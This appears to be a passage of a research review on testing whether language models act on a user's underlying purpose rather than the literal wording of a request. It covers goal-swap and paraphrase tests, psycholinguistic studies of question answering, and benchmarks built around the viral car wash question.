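# Testing whether language models track a user's purpose: changing the goal behind a fixed request, and rewording the request behind a fixed goal

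## The two tests and what each one predicts

A user who sends a request to a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude usually wants to achieve something beyond getting a reply. That goal, whether stated or implied, is the *purpose*, and what the words ask for at face value is the *literal request*. A reply that fits the words usually serves the purpose too, but when the two call for different replies, it matters which one the model acted on. A single good answer rarely shows this, so researchers use pairs of prompts. In some pairs they change the purpose and keep the request, so the model's action should change too. In others they reword or replace the request and keep the purpose, so the action should stay the same.

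Developers train language models to predict text, which is an imperfect guide to what its writer wanted. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) argue in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a model that relies too heavily on wording may give inconsistent answers to people who want the same thing but phrase it differently.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want the purpose behind instructions to count. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions. The Spec also sets a limit on this. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI faults a model that follows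 instructions only literally, but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgment in place of the user's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic wants any other training or instruction given to Claude to fit both the letter of that document and its underlying spirit, which applies the distinction between words and purpose to Anthropic's own instructions.

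### A trip of 50 metres

One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the user asks, "Should I walk or drive?" Walking is a sensible way to travel 50 metres, but the user's purpose requires driving, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most language models answer "walk".

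Li and colleagues point out that a model can answer "drive" without understanding the user's purpose. It may have registered that the car must make the trip, or it may have learned that "drive" is the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. Repeating the washing question cannot distinguish these explanations, so they change the purpose. The user now wants to buy a gift card at the same car wash, and the best answer becomes "walk". A model that answers "drive" out of habit will still do so.

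The washing question and the gift-card question together allow four outcomes. "Drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card is correct. "Drive" for both means that the model treats the car as necessary for the gift card too, and "walk" for both means that it misses the need for the car at the wash. "Walk" for the wash and "drive" for the gift card is wrong on both questions, even though the answer changed with the purpose.

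That last outcome is why the direction of a change has to enter the score. Li and colleagues use a measure called *selectivity*: how much more often a model picks an action when a condition calls for it than when it does not. For the car wash, let p(wash) be the share of runs in which the model answers "drive" when the user wants to wash the car, and p(card) the share in which it answers "drive" when the user wants a gift card. Then

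S = p(wash) − p(card).

A model that always gets both right scores 1 − 0 = 1. One that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that always answers "walk" scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always gets both wrong scores 0 − 1 = −1. A simpler measure is the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes after an edit. A model that always gets both wrong has a flip rate of 1, and one that chooses between the two answers at random with equal probability has a flip rate of about one half. A high flip rate alone is therefore weak evidence that the model follows the purpose.

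### Three manipulations and four kinds of model

The gift-card question is a *goal swap*, which changes the purpose but keeps the literal request word for word. A *paraphrase test* rewords the request but keeps its literal meaning and purpose. For example, the user still wants to wash the car but asks, "Is it better to go on foot or by car?"

A stronger way to hold the purpose fixed is the *request change with the purpose held*, in which the user asks for something literally different that serves the same purpose. Someone who wants to wash the car might ask, "What's the best way to get my car there?" This question is about how the car gets there, while the original was about how the user does. Taken at face value, the two questions have different answers, but for someone who wants a clean car they have the same answer.

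The expected effect of each manipulation depends on what drives the model's answers. We can imagine four pure types of model, though a real one is likely to be a mixture.

- An *intent-tracking model* acts on the user's purpose, however the user words the request.
- A *literal follower* understands the request perfectly well and ignores the purpose behind it.
- A surface-cue model reacts to a *surface cue*, meaning a word, number or stylistic feature that shifts the answer without bearing on the purpose. The figure "50" could be one.
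- A constant model always gives the same answer.

| Prompt | Intent-tracking model | Literal follower | Surface-cue model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: wash the car, "Should I walk or drive?" | Drive | Walk | Whatever the cue favours | Its one answer |
| Goal swap: buy a gift card, same question | Changes to walk | Stays at walk | Changes only if the edit touches a cue | Stays |
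| Paraphrase: wash the car, "Is it better to go on foot or by car?" | Stays at drive | Stays at walk | Changes only if the edit touches a cue | Stays |
| Request change with the purpose held: wash the car, "What's the best way to get my car there?" | Stays at drive | Changes to drive | Changes only if the edit touches a cue | Stays |

The paraphrase row is the easiest to over-interpret. The intent-tracking model keeps its answer, but so does the literal follower, because a paraphrase doesn't change the literal meaning. A model could pass thousands of paraphrase tests and still tell every user to walk to the car wash. A steady answer under rewording is evidence that the model isn't reacting to surface cues, but it doesn't show whether the model acts on the purpose or on the literal meaning. The predictions for the intent-tracking model and the literal follower differ only when the goal is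 swapped, or when the literal request changes and the purpose stays the same.

A model can pass either of these tests without tracking the user's purpose. A constant model that always answers "drive" passes when the request changes and the purpose stays fixed, and only the goal swap exposes it. A surface-cue model can pass the goal swap. If the words "gift card" happen to go with "walk" in its training text, and the word "wash" with "drive", it will switch its answer in the right direction without any grasp of why. A model keyed to the word "wash" would even match the intent-tracking column in every row of the table, since that word appears in every prompt where the answer should be "drive". Rewording the statement of the purpose as well as the request (the user wants to "get the mud off" the car) and using many scenarios would keep any single cue from determining the result.

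In practice the line between a paraphrase and a request change is blurry. Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a traveller who asks for the fastest way to Terminal B, or who mentions that a flight is boarding soon and asks whether there is a shortcut. They treat these as one goal in two phrasings. Yet the question about a shortcut is, read literally, a yes-or-no question, and a strict literal follower could answer "yes" and stop there. The mention of boarding also adds some urgency, so a somewhat different reply need not be a fault. Their contrasting case is a traveller who asks how crowded Terminal B is. That changes the goal, but it changes the question too, so a literal follower would also change its answer. To isolate the purpose, the literal request has to stay identical. (In the same paper Kunievsky and Evans turn both predictions into a formal measure, by splitting the variation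 in a model's answers into a part due to intent, a part due to wording and a remainder.)

It is also hard to decide how much weight the purpose should have against the wording of the request. Suppose the user who wants to wash the car asks for walking directions. A helpful model would probably point out that the car has to come along, and might well give the directions too, since the user may have a reason to go on foot first. Under strict scoring, neither that reply nor a question about the purpose of the trip counts as "stays" or "changes". But under the current Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, a model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request where it can and seek clarification as needed, so a fair scoring scheme cannot treat such replies as failures. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by making the model choose between two labelled options. This gives clean scores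 but, as they acknowledge, tests narrower behaviour than free-form advice.

### When the action should change

The goal-swap test predicts a change in action only when the two purposes call for different actions. Suppose the user wants to have the car's tyres inflated at the car wash instead of having the car washed. The car still has to make the trip, so the model should still answer "drive" and would be wrong to switch to "walk".

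Let a(r, g) be the action that best serves purpose g when the user makes request r. Changing the purpose from g to g′ should change the model's action only if a(r, g) ≠ a(r, g′). If the two are equal, the intent-tracking model, the literal follower and the constant model all keep the same action, so the pair cannot distinguish them. Such pairs can still detect models that change their answers whenever anything in the prompt changes. But a researcher who counted every unchanged answer as a failure to track the purpose would mark some correct answers as wrong.

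Someone therefore has to decide, before testing any model, which action each purpose calls for. Even the gift card example is not entirely clear-cut, since a user with a bad knee, or one who was about to drive past the car wash anyway, might reasonably take the car. Li and colleagues leave the decision to human raters. They keep a pair only if the edit reverses the action that raters prefer, and they drop scenarios in which both actions remain acceptable. Most edits in their benchmark keep the stated goal and change one fact that determines what the goal requires, for instance by turning a couch into a lamp. This differs slightly from a goal swap, but the same rule applies, because there is no reason to require a model to change its choice when the purpose changes if people would not change theirs.

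The couch and the lamp also illustrate a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ by one small edit to the feature under test. A smaller edit leaves fewer other explanations for a change in the answer. If the gift-card prompt were also longer or more polite, its length or politeness might partly explain a different answer.

### Origins in software testing

The logic of the two tests is older than chat assistants. In 2020, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented CheckList, a method for testing language software by its inputs and outputs alone, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took the idea from software engineers, who call it behavioural testing. Two of CheckList's test types descend from metamorphic tests, which check a relation between outputs. The tester needs to know only how a change to the input should affect the output, not the correct output for any one input.

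In an *invariance test*, the tester makes an edit that should not matter and expects the same prediction. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes an edit with a known effect and expects the prediction to change accordingly. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both on Google's commercial software for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Replacing one place name with another in tweets to airlines should not change the sentiment, but the software failed this test in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the software failed this directional test in 34.6% of cases.

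Ordinary accuracy scores had revealed little about such failures. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Both were right about 91% of the time on the standard test data. When the researchers changed a person's name in only one of the two questions, so that the questions could no longer be duplicates, BERT failed on 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa on 30.1%.

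In these terms, the paraphrase test is an invariance test, and the goal swap is a directional expectation test in which the tester expects a specific answer. Changing the request while keeping the purpose fixed is also an invariance test, but here the edit changes the literal meaning and the tester still expects the same action.

The other ancestor is the *contrast set*, which Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They start from an example x and consider all the inputs x′ that lie close to it, together with their correct labels y′:

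{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where d is some measure of distance between inputs and ε is a small number. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood. A model earns credit for *contrast consistency* only if it labels every member of the set correctly.

Contrast consistency is harder to achieve than accuracy on individual questions. Suppose half of the car wash questions concern washing and half concern gift cards. A model that always answers "drive" gets half of the questions right, but its contrast consistency is zero because it never gets both members of a pair right. A model that picks between the two answers at random, with equal odds, also gets half of the questions right on average, but it gets both members of a pair right only a quarter of the time.

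## The same question asked for different reasons: people and language models

Changing the goal behind a fixed request has a precedent in psychology. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, had a caller telephone 100 liquor merchants around San Francisco and ask each one, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (Jim Beam is a bourbon, and a fifth is a bottle of about 750 millilitres.) To change only the apparent reason for asking, the caller first said "I want to buy some bourbon" to half of the merchants and "I've got $5 to spend" to the other half.

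Almost every shop charged between $5.59 and $5.79, so the true answer was yes. A merchant could say yes, give the price, or do both. Clark expected the caller with $5 to get more yes-or-no answers, because someone on that budget plausibly wants a literal answer to the question.

| What the merchant said | After "I want to buy some bourbon" | After "I've got $5 to spend" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 28% | 32% |
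| Yes or no, plus the price | 20% | 34% |
| The price only | 48% | 32% |

Excluding a few replies that fitted none of these categories, 50% of merchants gave a yes or no after the bourbon sentence and 67% did so after the five-dollar sentence. The difference is in the direction Clark predicted, but it is significant only on a one-sided test (z = 1.74). About the same share of merchants mentioned the price in both cases (68% and 66%), but more of them also answered the literal question after the five-dollar sentence.

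The merchants' selectivity for yes-or-no answers was therefore only 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17. This doesn't mean they ignored the caller's purpose, because "It's $5.59" is a good answer for both callers, since the one with $5 can work out the rest. The two purposes make different replies slightly more natural but don't require them. Li and colleagues would have dropped this scenario for that reason. A language model that scored 0.17 here would be doing about as well as people.

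Merchants who heard no introduction behaved much like those who heard the bourbon sentence. In a separate experiment, Clark's caller asked 100 other merchants the question alone, with $6 instead of $5 for half of them, and 54% gave a yes or no. This fits the idea that the budget caused the shift, not just the extra sentence, though the comparison is between two experiments.

Clark also changed the request while keeping the caller's purpose fixed. In one experiment, the caller wanted to know when shops closed. When she asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", no merchants answered yes or no, and 97% told her the closing time. When she asked "Do you close before seven tonight?", 72% answered yes or no, and 84% told her the closing time. The wording had a large effect on the form of the reply and a smaller effect on whether she learned the closing time.

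Sometimes, though, a new wording signals a new purpose. When the caller asked restaurants "Do you accept Master Charge cards?", 94% of those that took the card just said yes. When the caller asked "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?", 89% of the restaurants that took cards named them. Clark's explanation is that someone with a single card would ask about that card, while someone who asks about "any kinds" probably owns several and needs to know which of them will work. So testers who reword a request have to check that people still infer the same purpose from it. If people infer a different purpose, a change in the model's answer may be correct.

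### Three models of an answerer

Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask?*, proposed three mathematical models of how people answer questions and applied them to Clark's whiskey calls. The models differ in what makes an answer good. Here w* is the true state of the world, q is the question, a is a possible answer, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each model assigns a probability to every answer and includes a term P(a) that favours short answers such as "yes".

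The *literal answerer* favours answers that convey the state of the world as a whole:

P(a | q, w*) ∝ P(a) × P(w* | q, a).

Here P(w* | q, a) is the probability a listener assigns to the true state w* after hearing answer a to question q. The question matters only because it determines what a word like "yes" means.

The *explicit answerer* favours answers that settle the question as the caller put it:

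P(a | q, w*) ∝ P(a) × P_q(w* | q, a).

The subscript means only the feature the question asks about counts, here whether the bottle costs more than $5. "Yes" and "$6" settle that equally well, so the respondent chooses "yes", which takes less effort to say. A respondent who answers this way is the literal follower from the car wash example.

The *pragmatic answerer* allows for several goals g that the questioner might have, and favours answers that are useful on average across them:

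P(a | q, w*) ∝ P(a) × Σ_g P(g | q) × P_g(w* | q, a).

P_g applies the same measure to whatever matters for goal g. The weight on each goal comes from Bayes' rule:

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g).

P(g) is how likely the goal was before the question, and P(q | g) is how likely someone with that goal would be to ask that question. To calculate P(q | g), Hawkins and colleagues assume that people prefer questions whose answers will teach them a lot about what they care about:

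P(q | g) ∝ exp( E[ D_KL( P_g(w | q, w*) ‖ P_g(w) ) ] − C(q) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the likely answer would change the questioner's beliefs about the feature that matters for the goal. E averages this over the possible states of the world, and C(q) is the penalty for asking the question. The questioner expects an explicit answerer, which prevents the two from reasoning about each other endlessly.

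A remark such as "I've got $5 to spend" changes what the caller probably wants, so it changes P(g). Only the pragmatic answerer's formula includes P(g), so the other two formulas predict the same answers for both callers.

### The whiskey calls in numbers

In the whiskey model, each state of the world combines a price from $1 to $10 with whether the shop takes credit cards. The caller may want to know the exact price, whether the price is above $5, or whether the shop takes cards. Hawkins and colleagues include the card goal, which played no part in Clark's experiment, because people also phone shops for reasons other than prices. They give it a probability of 40% in both contexts. After the bourbon sentence, they give each price goal 30%. After the five-dollar sentence, they give 54% to finding out whether the price is above $5 and 6% to finding out the exact price.

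As a simplified example, suppose that the bottle costs $6, that all ten prices were equally likely beforehand, and that the shop has a 50% chance of taking cards. A listener who hears "yes" still has five possible prices and gives the true one a probability of 0.2, while a listener who hears "$6" knows the price.

| What the caller wants to know | Value of "yes" | Value of "$6" | Weight after bourbon sentence | Weight after five-dollar sentence |
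|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact price | 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Whether it is above $5 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Whether the shop takes cards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After the bourbon sentence, the weighted sum of the values is 0.56 for "yes" and 0.80 for "$6". After the five-dollar sentence, "yes" rises to 0.75 while "$6" stays at 0.80. The exact price has lost most of its advantage, and "yes" takes less effort to say.

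The full model also uses the question as evidence about the goal. After the bourbon sentence, it gives the exact price a probability of .18 and the correct yes-or-no answer a probability of .44. After the five-dollar sentence, these probabilities are .11 and .49. The explicit answerer treats the two callers the same, as its formula implies.

This matches the direction of Clark's result, but the match is loose. Hawkins and colleagues chose the goal weights by hand, so the exercise shows that inferring goals could produce the shift, but not that the merchants did infer them. The model also has no reply of the form "yes, it's $5.59", which grew most in Clark's data, from 20% to 34%. And it gives roughly 40% of its probability to replies other than the correct price or the correct yes or no, whereas real merchants presumably rarely quoted wrong prices. Hawkins and colleagues describe the exercise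 as a first, qualitative test.

They got firmer evidence from a guessing game in which they controlled the goals. Four animals (a dalmatian, a poodle, a Siamese cat and a whale) stood behind four gates. The questioner was looking for one of them and could ask only about "dalmatian", "dog", "pet" or "animal", and the answerer could open one gate. Someone looking for the dalmatian would ask for it by name, so a question about a dog suggests the poodle. The explicit answerer favors neither dog, but the 114 participants mostly opened the poodle's gate. Over all four questions, the pragmatic answerer's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.95, against 0.80 for the explicit answerer.

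In a pilot whose instructions emphasized the game's limits less, the answers looked like a mixture of the pragmatic and explicit models. The pilot had other flaws, but it suggests that people don't always reason about why someone asked a question, even when they can.

### A blanket for a sleepover or for a mirror

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, wrote goal swaps with a sharper contrast than Clark's and gave them to people and language models. Each of the twelve stories had two contexts with the same question and available options. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins print one of the stories in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*. Someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?" There is no blanket, but there is bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. The sleeping bag is the best substitute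 in the context where a friend is having a sleepover, and the bubble wrap is best in the one where a roommate has to pack a large mirror. The pillow is the item most like a blanket in general, and the carpet is no use for either purpose.

The analysis included 119 participants, who wrote free-form answers and each saw only one context of any story. Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested several models on the stories, most thoroughly the davinci-003 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They used four prompts: the story alone, and the story after an example that contained only an explanation of the reasoning, only a worked answer, or both.

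| Options named in the reply | People | GPT-3, no example | GPT-3, explanation only | GPT-3, worked answer | GPT-3, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most relevant | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| The generally most similar | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Another partial selection | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| The unrelated one | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All of them | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
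| None | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other replies | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

People named only the most relevant option in a third of their replies. In another third, they named some other subset, such as the sleeping bag and the pillow. They named different options in the two contexts and almost never named every option.

Without an example, GPT-3 named only the most relevant option in 6% of replies and listed everything in 42%. With a worked example, it named only the most relevant option in 54%, well above the human figure, and stopped listing everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 couldn't find the right kind of relevance on its own but responded strongly to an example. The example also had to involve what the items were for. GPT-3 did worse on the paired stories when given examples from an earlier experiment, in which general similarity was often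 enough.

A worked answer, however, shows both which option counts as relevant and that a good reply names just one. We can partly separate these effects by looking only at replies that name some but not all of the options. Among those, GPT-3 named only the most relevant option in 13% of cases without an example, 50% with the explanation and 57% with the worked answer, compared with 43% for people. So the explanation accounted for most of the improvement in GPT-3's selection, even though GPT-3 still listed everything in 39% of its replies with it. The worked answer mainly changed the format. With it, GPT-3 also began naming the useless option, in 8% of its replies, which people never did.

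The order of the options also makes the 54% weaker evidence of intent tracking. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed people the options in random order, but always put the most relevant option first for the models, to give them the best chance. When the purpose changed, the new correct option therefore moved to the front of the list. A model that had learned from the example to name one item could have passed the goal swap perfectly by always naming the first. GPT-3 can't have done this every time, because it failed to give the best option alone in nearly half of its replies, but the option's position may have helped.

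GPT-3 is several generations behind the systems people use at the end of 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to theirs. The paired stories remain a good design, and replies that list everything are still a problem.

### When a reply lists every option

If a tester checks only whether the reply contains the right option, a model that lists every option will get full marks whatever the user's purpose.

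Selectivity corrects this. A model that always lists everything scores 0 because it mentions the sleeping bag as often for the mirror as for the sleepover. If a model lists everything in a share L of its replies to each context, it mentions the sleeping bag in at least a share L of its replies about the mirror, so its selectivity cannot exceed 1 − L. Based on the overall shares in the table, this limit is 0.58 for GPT-3 without an example and 0.97 for people.

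A bare "no" in both contexts also scores zero, but a friend who needs something soft to sleep on would much rather hear the list, so it makes sense to report separately how often replies mention the option in each context. The list scores 1 in the right context and 1 in the wrong one, the bare "no" scores 0 in both, and a reply that names only the best option scores 1 in the right context and 0 in the wrong one.

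Counting mentions can still underrate a longer reply. "You could take the sleeping bag, and I also have a pillow, a carpet and some bubble wrap" names every item but makes clear which one suits a sleepover. It would be better to score such replies by the item they recommend. If the tester treats the first item named as the recommendation, the prompt has to list the options in random order. Otherwise, a model that copies the list will seem to make recommendations.

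*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies a related idea to the questions that models ask. In this benchmark, a model plans a task and can question an operator about facts it lacks. Each fact that would change the plan has a "twin" that looks equally important but would not change it, so asking about everything earns no credit. Three models that asked questions regularly learned the relevant facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the twins. This advantage disappeared on one set of large tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. A goal-swap test could include similar twins, which would be options that look equally relevant but serve neither purpose.

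Whether it is a mistake to list everything depends partly on what a longer reply costs. Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, built this into a successor to the pragmatic answerer. (A polar question is a yes-or-no question.) In the 2015 model a goal was something the questioner wanted to find out. In the new one it is a *decision problem*, which consists of the options open to the questioner, how much each is worth to them, and what they believe about the world. The model favours replies r with a high value of

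U(r) = (1 − β) × informativeness + β × usefulness − c × number of items named,

where β sets how much usefulness for the decision counts against general informativeness, and c is the cost of naming an item.

One of their examples is a customer who asks for iced tea in a bar that has only soda, iced coffee and Chardonnay. Linglib, an online library that restates theories of language as formal code, contains a simplified version of the calculation, with both β and c close to 0.96. On a ten-point scale of usefulness, a bare "no" scores 3.4, an offer of iced coffee 5.6, and the full list 7.1, because the list also helps a customer who would prefer one of the other drinks. With the other terms included, the totals are about 4.3 for iced coffee, 4.0 for the full list and 3.2 for the bare "no". Iced coffee scores highest only because the calculation subtracts a penalty for each item mentioned, and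 the list has three items. If the penalty per item were below about 0.78, the full list would score highest.

Two answerers with identical beliefs about the customer could therefore give different replies just because writing takes one of them less effort. Tsvilodub and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. Their participants had to type every word because the experiment blocked copying and pasting, and people may be more sensitive to that effort than a language model is. The researchers suggested that penalizing length might bring the models' replies closer to people's. So when a model lists everything, we can't tell whether it can track the purpose. A simple way to find out would be to tell it to offer only one item in both contexts.

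### Language models inside a model of the questioner

Hawkins and colleagues had set the goal weights for the whiskey calls by hand. For the 2025 model, they asked people to rate how much each option would be worth to someone who wanted a particular item, and used those ratings in the calculation. They compared the model with people's answers in three studies: a new version of Clark's credit card questions with 25 participants, 30 stories like the iced tea one, and the 12 paired stories from 2023.

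For the iced tea stories, the model assigned a probability of 62% to offering only the best substitute, 22% to a bare "no" and 14% to offering a similar but less suitable item. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025), in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, report that people gave these answers 52%, 20% and 18% of the time. The order is the same, but people listed every available item in 10% of their answers, while the model did so less than 1% of the time.

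The paired stories changed the goal behind the same request, and people again named the option that suited the context more often. The fitted weight on usefulness, β, was 0.96 for the iced tea stories but only 0.29 for the paired stories, even though the paired stories were the ones that varied the purpose. Because Hawkins and colleagues fitted the weights to each study separately, a good fit shows that the model can describe people's answers after adjustment. It would be stronger evidence if weights from one study predicted the answers in another.

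For models of this kind, a researcher must also write out every possible goal and reply in advance. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for parts of that work. In the fullest version, it proposed goals the questioner might have, alternative questions and possible replies. It also judged how useful each option would be and whether each reply was true. Explicit formulas then combined its outputs to infer the goal and choose a reply.

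The fullest version fitted people's answers about as well as the hand-built model did, and better than a single prompt that described the same reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini answer in one step. GPT-4o-mini estimated usefulness well, with ratings that correlated with people's at 0.92. It was less reliable at judging whether a reply was true, which seems to have led to too many offers of irrelevant items in some versions. The goals it proposed were plausible but narrower than people's, focusing more on the item in the question and less on the social side of the situation.

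A comparison in the same paper weakens this evidence that inferring goals makes answers more human. One component estimated how likely someone would be to ask the question, given a goal. When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the goal from that component's prompt, the results changed only a little. This is probably because they used the 30 single-context stories. Iced coffee, for example, is both the drink most like iced tea and the best substitute for it, so a model can often choose well from general similarity alone. In the paired stories, the pillow stays the most similar item while the best one changes. Rerunning the comparison with those stories would show whether the inferred goal affects the answers.

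People's explanations give some independent support for the role of goals. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 50 people why a reply that offered one particular alternative was reasonable. People cited the questioner's goals or preferences in 43% of the explanations, features that mattered for those goals in 20%, and general similarity in 21%. They were justifying a reply that someone else had written, so their explanations don't show how people choose their own replies.

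### Giving the goal to the speaker

A 2025 experiment on politeness resembles a goal swap, but it keeps the question fixed and changes the goal behind the answer rather than the goal behind the question. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models scenes such as one in which someone has baked a cake and asks, "How did my cake taste?" The person answering has a true opinion of between one and five stars, and the model picks which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", that person might use. The prompt sets one of three goals for the answer: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to balance both.

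To measure the effect, Murthy and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of polite speech to the choices. One of its parameters, φ, describes the balance that a speaker seems to want to convey, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. In an earlier study of people, φ was 0.49 when the goal was to inform, 0.37 when it was to be kind and 0.36 when it was to do both. When the prompt set a goal of informing or being kind, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI shifted in the expected direction, and further than people did. The weight that models gave to actually informing the listener changed with the goal much as it did for people, but the weights on kindness and on the speaker's own image did not follow the human pattern.

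This shows that a stated goal can change what a model chooses to say. But the goal belongs to the speaker, or to the model in the speaker's role, not to the person asking about the cake. An instruction to make someone feel good is also a request about the reply, so a model that follows instructions literally would obey it too. A test that changed the user's goal would have the baker ask the same question once before entering the cake in a competition and once after the guests had gone home. The model would have to work out how frank to be from the baker's situation, without being told.

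### Recent models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the twelve paired stories on 2026 models. The nearest recent evidence comes from *XYBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions that rest on a misconception, many of them from question-and-answer sites. For instance, a user might ask how to get the last three characters of a file name when they want the file's extension, which can be longer than three characters. The benchmark scores separately how well a reply addresses the stated request and the intended one.

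The models addressed the stated request in 75% to 92% of cases and the intended one in 33% to 71%. On the two question-and-answer sources, the best models identified the underlying misconception 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for the human reference answers. On a new, hand-collected set of questions, the best model reached 52% and people 79%. Recent models therefore still often answer the literal request and miss its purpose, at least when the user has misunderstood the problem. But each question has only one purpose, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would change its answer if the purpose changed. A model may also miss the intended request because it lacks the technical knowledge to spot the user's mistake.

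The form of the test also matters. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) uses the same items to compare how well models judge whether a reply suits its context and how well they write a suitable reply. Many models were substantially more accurate as judges. A model may therefore do better on a test that asks it to choose between two practical options than on one that lets it write its own advice. Free replies also bring back the problem of how to score a list.

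## The car wash question and paired tests of practical advice

The car wash question first appeared in a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the poster tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and that all four recommended walking. The question then reached the technology forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

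Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single interface, put the question to 53 models a few days later. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". When Opper repeated the question ten times, five models chose "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 gave both answers.

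A common objection was that people would fail too, so Opper had the company Rapidata give 10,000 people the same two options. Of the respondents, 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better, but the human figure is low for a question with an obvious answer. People who only have to press one of two buttons may not think for long, and the question omits the car's location.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics took the answers as proof that the models weren't intelligent, while defenders thought the question left out too much. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the failing models were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off.

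A correct answer also did not always show that a model had understood the purpose of the trip. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, passed the single run by arguing that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them takes energy. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Wunderlich could spot this because the test required models to explain their answers. A model that tends to recommend driving whatever the errand would also have passed, perhaps with a sensible-sounding explanation, and only something like the gift-card question would reveal this.

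### Scoring both versions of a scenario

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a general measurement of how models handle *hidden constraints*, which are requirements that follow from a user's goal but aren't stated in the prompt, such as the car having to be at the car wash. Each scenario offers one action that satisfies the constraint (drive) and a shortcut that some prominent detail makes attractive (walk, because it's close). The constraint applies in the Active version of the scenario. The Removed version is edited so that it no longer applies, which makes the shortcut the better choice.

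Let p_A be the share of runs in which a model picks the constraint-respecting action in the Active version, and p_R the share in which it picks that same action in the Removed version. The measures are then:

- selectivity, as before, now written S = p_A − p_R
- balanced accuracy, SBA = ½ (p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S) / 2
- over-application, p_R, which means acting on a constraint that isn't there
- under-application, 1 − p_A, which means missing one that is.

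For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, p_A was 0.92 and p_R was 0.31, so it missed constraints 8% of the time and over-applied them 31% of the time. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy was ½ (0.92 + 0.69) = 0.805.

A test with only Active versions would report just the 0.92. We can work out how far that figure flatters a model by subtracting the balanced accuracy from it:

p_A − SBA = ½ (p_R − (1 − p_A)).

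The right-hand side is half the difference between over-application and under-application. If a model makes the two errors equally often, its Active score equals its balanced accuracy. If it over-applies more often, its Active score is too high, by about 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.5 for a model that always drives, which scores 1 on the Active versions and 0.5 on the pairs.

### Changing the distance

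For models whose weights are public, Li and colleagues could measure more than the final choice. They added the text "Final:" after the prompt and calculated how probable the model found WALK and DRIVE as the next word. The score is

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE),

which is positive when the model favours walking. A score of 2.2 means odds of about nine to one for walking, and a score of 13.8 means odds of about a million to one.

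They then varied the distance over 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop. For coffee, the score should fall from "walk" to "drive" as the trip gets longer. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance, so a model that treats the car's presence as a strict requirement should stay on the "drive" side throughout, and Li and colleagues expected its curve to be flat. The alternative is that the requirement is just one consideration to weigh against the distance. In that case the car wash curve would look like the coffee curve, moved towards "drive" by some roughly constant amount δ:

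s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ.

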